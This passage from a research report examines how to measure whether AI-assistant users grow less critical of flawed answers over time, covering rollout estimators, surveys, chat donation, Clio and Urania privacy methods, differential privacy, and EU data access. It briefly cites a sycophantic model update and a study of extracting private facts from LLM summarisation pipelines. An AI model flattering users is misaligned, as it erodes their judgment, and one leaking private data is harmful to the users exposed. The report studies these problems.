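- De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille compare people whose access has just changed with people whose access hasn't.
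- Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess use data from people without the treatment to predict what would have happened to those with it.

In the example, these methods would give an estimate of +2 for the first month of use and no estimate for the second, because everyone has the assistant by month 3. A rollout meant to measure slow changes should therefore keep some people without the assistant for as long as possible.

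Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results from all four estimators and from the simple regression. Most of their productivity effect appeared in the first month and then held steady, so there was little growth over time to bias the simple regression. Users' standards might change more slowly, in which case the choice of method would matter much more.

The effects of AI use can take months to build. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues that used 30 months of data on students who took up AI at different times. Homework scores rose by 18%, while closed-book exam scores fell by 20%. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* reports that the decline in exam scores built up over about six months and averaged only 13% across all months after students started using AI.

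The corrected estimators don't solve the problem of people choosing when to start. A student who is losing interest in school may turn to AI for that reason, and their exam scores might have fallen anyway. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare households that had started using ChatGPT with those that hadn't yet, but notes that changing needs could similarly affect both ChatGPT use and ordinary web searches. The study therefore also examined a change whose date users couldn't choose: on 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without an account. The study measured how much people searched but didn't measure how they judged the answers.

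### A survey that is running before access changes

The studies of bans, outages and rollouts had records of code, trades or chats from before access changed, but no earlier ratings of fixed answers. Researchers can't collect those ratings afterward. Since bans and outages often come without warning, the survey has to be running already:

1. Every month, people in several countries and workplaces judge saved answers, some flawed and some sound, with a new set each time.
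2. They report which assistants they use and how often, so that researchers can identify the regular users before anything happens.
3. When access changes somewhere, researchers add a round after one week and another after two, then return to the monthly schedule.
4. They ask everyone in the affected group to continue, including people who have switched assistants or used a VPN, and record what they are using.
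5. They keep going for several months after access returns.

If each person judges ten flawed answers per round, a survey of about 160 regular users in each country would have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point effect in the first example. This assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's judgments, as in the earlier calculation for trials. If half of the users get around the ban, the measured effect shrinks to 3 points and researchers need about 650 users per country. If they also can't tell who used the assistant before the ban, the measured effect falls to 1.2 points and they need about 4,100 people per country.

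Adding respondents won't separate the ban's effect from the effect of something else that happens in the affected country at the same time. Comparing that country with several others would show how much acceptance normally varies between countries. Researchers can also pretend the ban began earlier, as Kreitmeir and Raschky did, and check that they find no effect. Rollouts across dozens of teams or schools are less vulnerable to a single local event.

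Restoring access provides another test. If users became less accepting of flawed answers during a ban because they were without the assistant, they should start to become more accepting again once they resume using it. An unrelated event could produce this fall and rise only if it began and ended at about the same times as the ban.

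## Who can measure drift, and how privacy limits it

Studying drift in ordinary use requires each user's conversations linked over months, the text of the answers so auditors can grade them, the user's reactions, and the model version that wrote each answer.

| Who | Same user over months | Text of answers | Reactions | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | Yes, for accounts whose chats they keep | Yes, until they delete it | Clicks, follow-ups and regenerations | Yes, including unannounced changes |
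| Academics with public logs | Roughly, often through scrambled network addresses | In some logs | Follow-ups or votes | Usually |
| Participants who donate their chats | Yes, for chats they haven't deleted | Yes | Follow-ups, plus anything a survey asks | Often only a product name |

Regulators hold none of these records and have to get them from the companies.

Even providers don't have all the logs needed to measure drift. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announces a system that keeps business customers' data in cloud storage the customers control. If a company adopts it, the logs for a drift study would be held by that company rather than Anthropic. Public logs are open to anyone, but their users aren't typical. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that WildChat contains more casual and creative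 use than Claude's own traffic.

### Asking users for their chats

In a *data donation* study, participants download their chat history and give it to researchers, who can also ask them to rate saved answers. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so the study doesn't need the provider's agreement.

Such a study doesn't need to be huge. By the earlier estimate, detecting a drop in objections to errors from 40% to 30% takes about 1,800 audited answers from the first month and 3,000 from the twelfth. A hundred donors could supply these if each gave 18 answers from the first month and 30 from the twelfth, and a few hundred donors would allow for differences between users.

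Some recent studies have obtained chats from participants, but over periods too short to measure drift. The trial by Zhao and colleagues covered two weeks, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues followed up after about two days. WildChat covers a longer period, but researchers can't ask its users to rate anything afterward.

Donors may delete embarrassing chats before sharing their history, including those in which they relied on a bad answer. Their chats also mention other people, such as a sick friend or a client, who haven't agreed to take part. A chat history may label an answer "GPT-4o" without showing whether it came before or after an update, so researchers would have to work out the version from the date.

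### How Clio summarizes conversations

Anthropic studies its own logs with Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation in a sample and records *facets*, such as the language or what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary code records simpler facets, such as the number of messages.
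2. Software converts each description of what the user wanted into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts them into clusters.
3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
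5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still reveals private information.
6. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad topics to narrow ones, for analysts to browse.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the right topic. In a test on 5,000 real conversations, an automated check found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final cluster summaries.

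These protections rely on language models following instructions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) found that an attacker can still extract private facts despite layered protections of this kind. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from data it was about to publish, and they couldn't.

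An analyst could have Clio record whether the user objected to an error, then compare monthly totals. But Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the published accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgments about the user's emotions or the model's behavior. If analysts ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small, so the question needs a "nothing notable" option. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters, so a study of change should use fixed categories. People should also check a sample of the labels from each period.

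### OpenAI's classifiers and data clean room

OpenAI used a similar approach for the study by Chatterji and colleagues. The study used about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard. Software removed personal identifiers, then language models sorted the messages into categories. None of the researchers saw what users had written.

To compare use across occupations and education levels, the team also had to match ChatGPT accounts with outside information about their owners. It did this in a *data clean room*, a secure system that runs only queries approved in advance. United Nations University reports that the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users. The study excluded business and education accounts, people under 18 and anyone who wasn't logged in.

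A drift study could use the same arrangement to match people's ratings of saved answers with their usage records. The researchers would learn, for example, whether the heaviest users had become more lenient, without seeing any individual's chats or ratings.

### Why separate conversations can hide drift

A random sample of conversations can show how users behave on average in each month, but not whether any of them changed. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users in January, who object to 40% of the serious errors they encounter. By December, half of them have left and 500 newcomers have arrived:

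| Group | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 who stayed | 40% | 30% |
| The 500 who left | 40% | – |
| The 500 newcomers | – | 50% |
| Everyone, from separate conversations | 40% | 40% |

The true average is 40% in both months even though everyone who stayed became less likely to object, so adding more conversations wouldn't reveal the change.

Most published analyses do not follow individual users over time. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that Clio never examines a specific individual's behavior when used for this kind of research. Anthropic's study of coding expertise covered about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of 1.7 sessions each over seven months. Following 4,000 people for 100 sessions each would have produced the same number of sessions and been far more useful for studying drift.

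OpenAI regularly publishes statistics called Signals, which cover messages from July 2024 to September 2026. They show trends in how people use ChatGPT, but someone who downloads them can't follow individual users.

*User-level totals* would solve this problem without releasing anyone's chats. For each user and month, the provider would count the serious errors that auditors found in a sample of answers and how many of them the user objected to. It would calculate how much each user's objection rate changed between the two dates and publish only the average change, its spread and the number of users. In the example, the average change among users who stayed would be −10 points. The provider should also publish how many users left and how often they had objected before leaving.

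Providers already have the means to measure drift. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* classifies each user by the language they use in the most messages, which requires combining messages from the same account. Anthropic can link Clio results to accounts when it investigates misuse, though only a few authorized employees can see them. The privacy terms for its research interviews also allow it to combine a person's answers with summaries of their Claude use, and to analyze repeat interviews together to see how the person's views have changed.

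### How much noise privacy requires

A minimum group size doesn't always protect individuals. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium frustration. Even if the report leaves out the "high" category because it is too small, readers can work out that it contains one conversation.

*Differential privacy* provides a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to the results. In the definition used by Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, Google's counterpart to Clio, two datasets are neighbors if one contains a single record that the other lacks. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any set of possible results,

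probability with one dataset ≤ *e*^ε × probability with its neighbor.

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about a particular record. At ε = 1, including a record can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely.

Suppose a provider wants to publish the average of one value between 0 and 1 from each of 10,000 users, such as the share of errors to which they objected. Changing one user's value can move the average by at most 1/10,000. The usual method adds noise from a *Laplace distribution*, which has a sharp peak at zero, with a scale of

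(largest effect of one user)/ε = (1/10,000)/1 = 0.0001.

At ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 0.0001, or a hundredth of a percentage point. But each release reveals more about the same people, and the values of ε add up. To keep the total at 1 over 24 monthly releases, the provider can use an ε of only 1/24 for each. The scale then rises to 24 × 0.0001 = 0.0024, or about a quarter of a percentage point.

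The standard deviation of Laplace noise is √2 times its scale. The table compares this standard deviation with the sampling error for a yes-or-no question on which users are evenly split.

| Users in the group | Noise, single release | Noise in each of 24 releases | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.014 points | 0.34 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.14 points | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
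| 100 | 1.4 points | 34 points | 5 points |

For 10,000 users, the noise added to protect privacy is a smaller problem than sampling error, even with monthly releases. For 100 users, which was enough for OpenAI's clean room, monthly figures would be useless. A provider could therefore publish a reliable trend for all its users, but not for a group as small as the translators in one small country.

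Publishing fewer numbers requires much less noise. If the provider releases only the average change per user over the two years, each user contributes one number between −1 and 1. The noise for 1,000 users then has a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, compared with 4.8 points when subtracting the first monthly figure from the last. User-level totals are therefore better for both privacy and measuring drift, as long as the provider links each user's conversations internally.

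The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini. Its total ε was at most 0.04, which is very strict, but that guarantee covers each conversation separately. For someone with 25 conversations in the data, the guarantee for all of them together weakens to 25 × 0.04 = 1. A drift study links each person's conversations, so it should count all of a person's conversations as one record.

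### What noise can't do for text

Adding noise can protect privacy in numerical data, but it doesn't work for text. Adding Laplace noise to a legal answer, for example, would make it impossible to check whether the advice is right. Tamkin and colleagues chose less formal privacy protections for Clio because its output consists of written descriptions.

Urania gets around this by never showing the conversations to the model that writes the final summaries. Another model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of typically about 200. After noise is added to the keyword counts, the summarizing model sees only the most common keywords in each cluster. These are enough to describe a topic, but keywords like "contract" and "summary" don't show whether the assistant missed an important clause.

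To protect users' privacy, graders have to read the answers inside the provider's systems, or with the users' permission, and only their totals can be made public. Users' reactions are easier to count. In image conversations about social media trends, Tucker-Ray and colleagues found that users started again with nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. But noise prevented precise comparisons of features such as the number of words in a conversation.

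### Keeping chats long enough

For a large service, deleted text and unlinked conversations are bigger obstacles to measuring drift than noise is. Stanford (2025) reports that all six AI companies in one study used chats for training by default, and that some kept them indefinitely. Other companies delete chats sooner, and users can often delete their own.

A provider that deletes chats after 30 days could grade a sample each month and keep only the scores. But it couldn't regrade the old answers if it later replaced its LLM judge, or check whether January's errors were easier to notice than December's. It could avoid both problems by asking a few thousand users for permission to keep their chats for a year, though users who agree may be less cautious than those who refuse.

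Privacy is a good reason not to keep every chat. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots (2025)* describes chatbot conversations as more intimate than search queries. A year of linked chats could identify someone even without a name, because their job, town and illness may come up in different conversations. Courts can also demand stored chats. Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* reports that OpenAI's chief executive wants chats to have the same kind of legal protection as conversations with doctors and lawyers.

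### What providers gain and what they let others see

A provider has little commercial reason to look for drift, because users who are easier to satisfy complain less and may be less likely to cancel. OpenAI is also bringing advertising to ChatGPT across Europe, which gives it another reason to keep people using the service. A company that found its users had become less critical could choose not to publish the result.

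But both companies have published unflattering findings, including OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update and Anthropic's study of conversations that could distort users' judgment. They also have reasons for secrecy unrelated to hiding drift. Tamkin and colleagues say usage data could reveal information about a company's customers to its competitors.

In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR design their own studies of Claude use. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio and gave back only totals and cluster descriptions. Anthropic could review the groups' work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. The groups were otherwise free to publish, even if the results were inconvenient for Anthropic.

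The arrangement still left Anthropic with a lot of control. It chose partners it already knew, and its team decided which results to share. It altered or removed less than 5% of the clusters in each study and told the researchers why. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading clusters. Nobody outside the company could check these decisions, because the researchers weren't allowed to read the conversations.

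The Stanford group found that people usually adapted Claude's work instead of using it unchanged. Repeating that measurement on the same people a year later could reveal a drop in scrutiny, but each study uses its own random sample. Anthropic says separate samples make it harder to identify people by combining studies, and that it would have to reconsider its privacy rules if it supported research that follows users over time.

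Cost is another obstacle, and most of it comes from staff time rather than computing. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, but the pilot was slow and expensive because staff had to refine the questions, carry out legal and privacy reviews, and read every cluster description before sharing it.

OpenAI (2026) launched its own program for outside researchers, the Economic Research Exchange, in June. Applicants propose a question about the economic effects of AI and explain how approved use of OpenAI's data would help answer it. OpenAI may then invite applicants to discuss proposals that match its current research priorities. A study of whether workers check AI output less carefully over time might qualify, but OpenAI would decide.

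### Access under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act could let researchers get data without a company's invitation. Article 40(4) allows officially vetted researchers to request data from very large platforms and search engines to study *systemic risks*, such as harm to public health, elections or users' mental well-being. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data and doesn't require the same vetting, but it would be of little use for studying drift because most chats are private.

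On 31 August 2026, the EU classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations. As of early December 2026, researchers therefore can't yet use Article 40(4) of the Act to get data from ChatGPT.

It is unclear whether they will be able to study ordinary conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports that the decision covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat function. However, the law requires a company to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, argue that the chat function could count as one.

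If that argument fails, researchers might still study whether people become less critical of AI answers based on web searches. They would have to connect this to a systemic risk, for example by showing that users increasingly accept wrong medical information. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using Article 40(4) to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

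Access to logs wouldn't be enough. OpenAI never collected ratings of saved answers, so researchers would also need to survey users who agree to have their survey responses matched with their records.

### Independent audits

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, proposed in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that AI companies share chat logs with researchers through clean rooms and differential privacy. It also recommended publishing statistics on sensitive uses such as health care and education. These measures would help, but outsiders would still have to trust the companies' classifiers unless someone independent could compare the classifiers' labels with the chats.

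The Digital Services Act will require independent audits of ChatGPT, but these check whether a company meets its legal duties, which don't include measuring users' standards. Safety testing offers a closer model. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems that employees have, for safety reviews.

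An audit of drift could work in a similar way. The auditor would publish the analysis plan first, then choose users at random from those who had agreed to take part. Experts bound by confidentiality would work inside the company's systems, grading the answers and checking a sample of the labels assigned to users' reactions. The company could remove private information from the report, but it couldn't block the main result. The auditor would also need a complete list of model updates, including unannounced ones.
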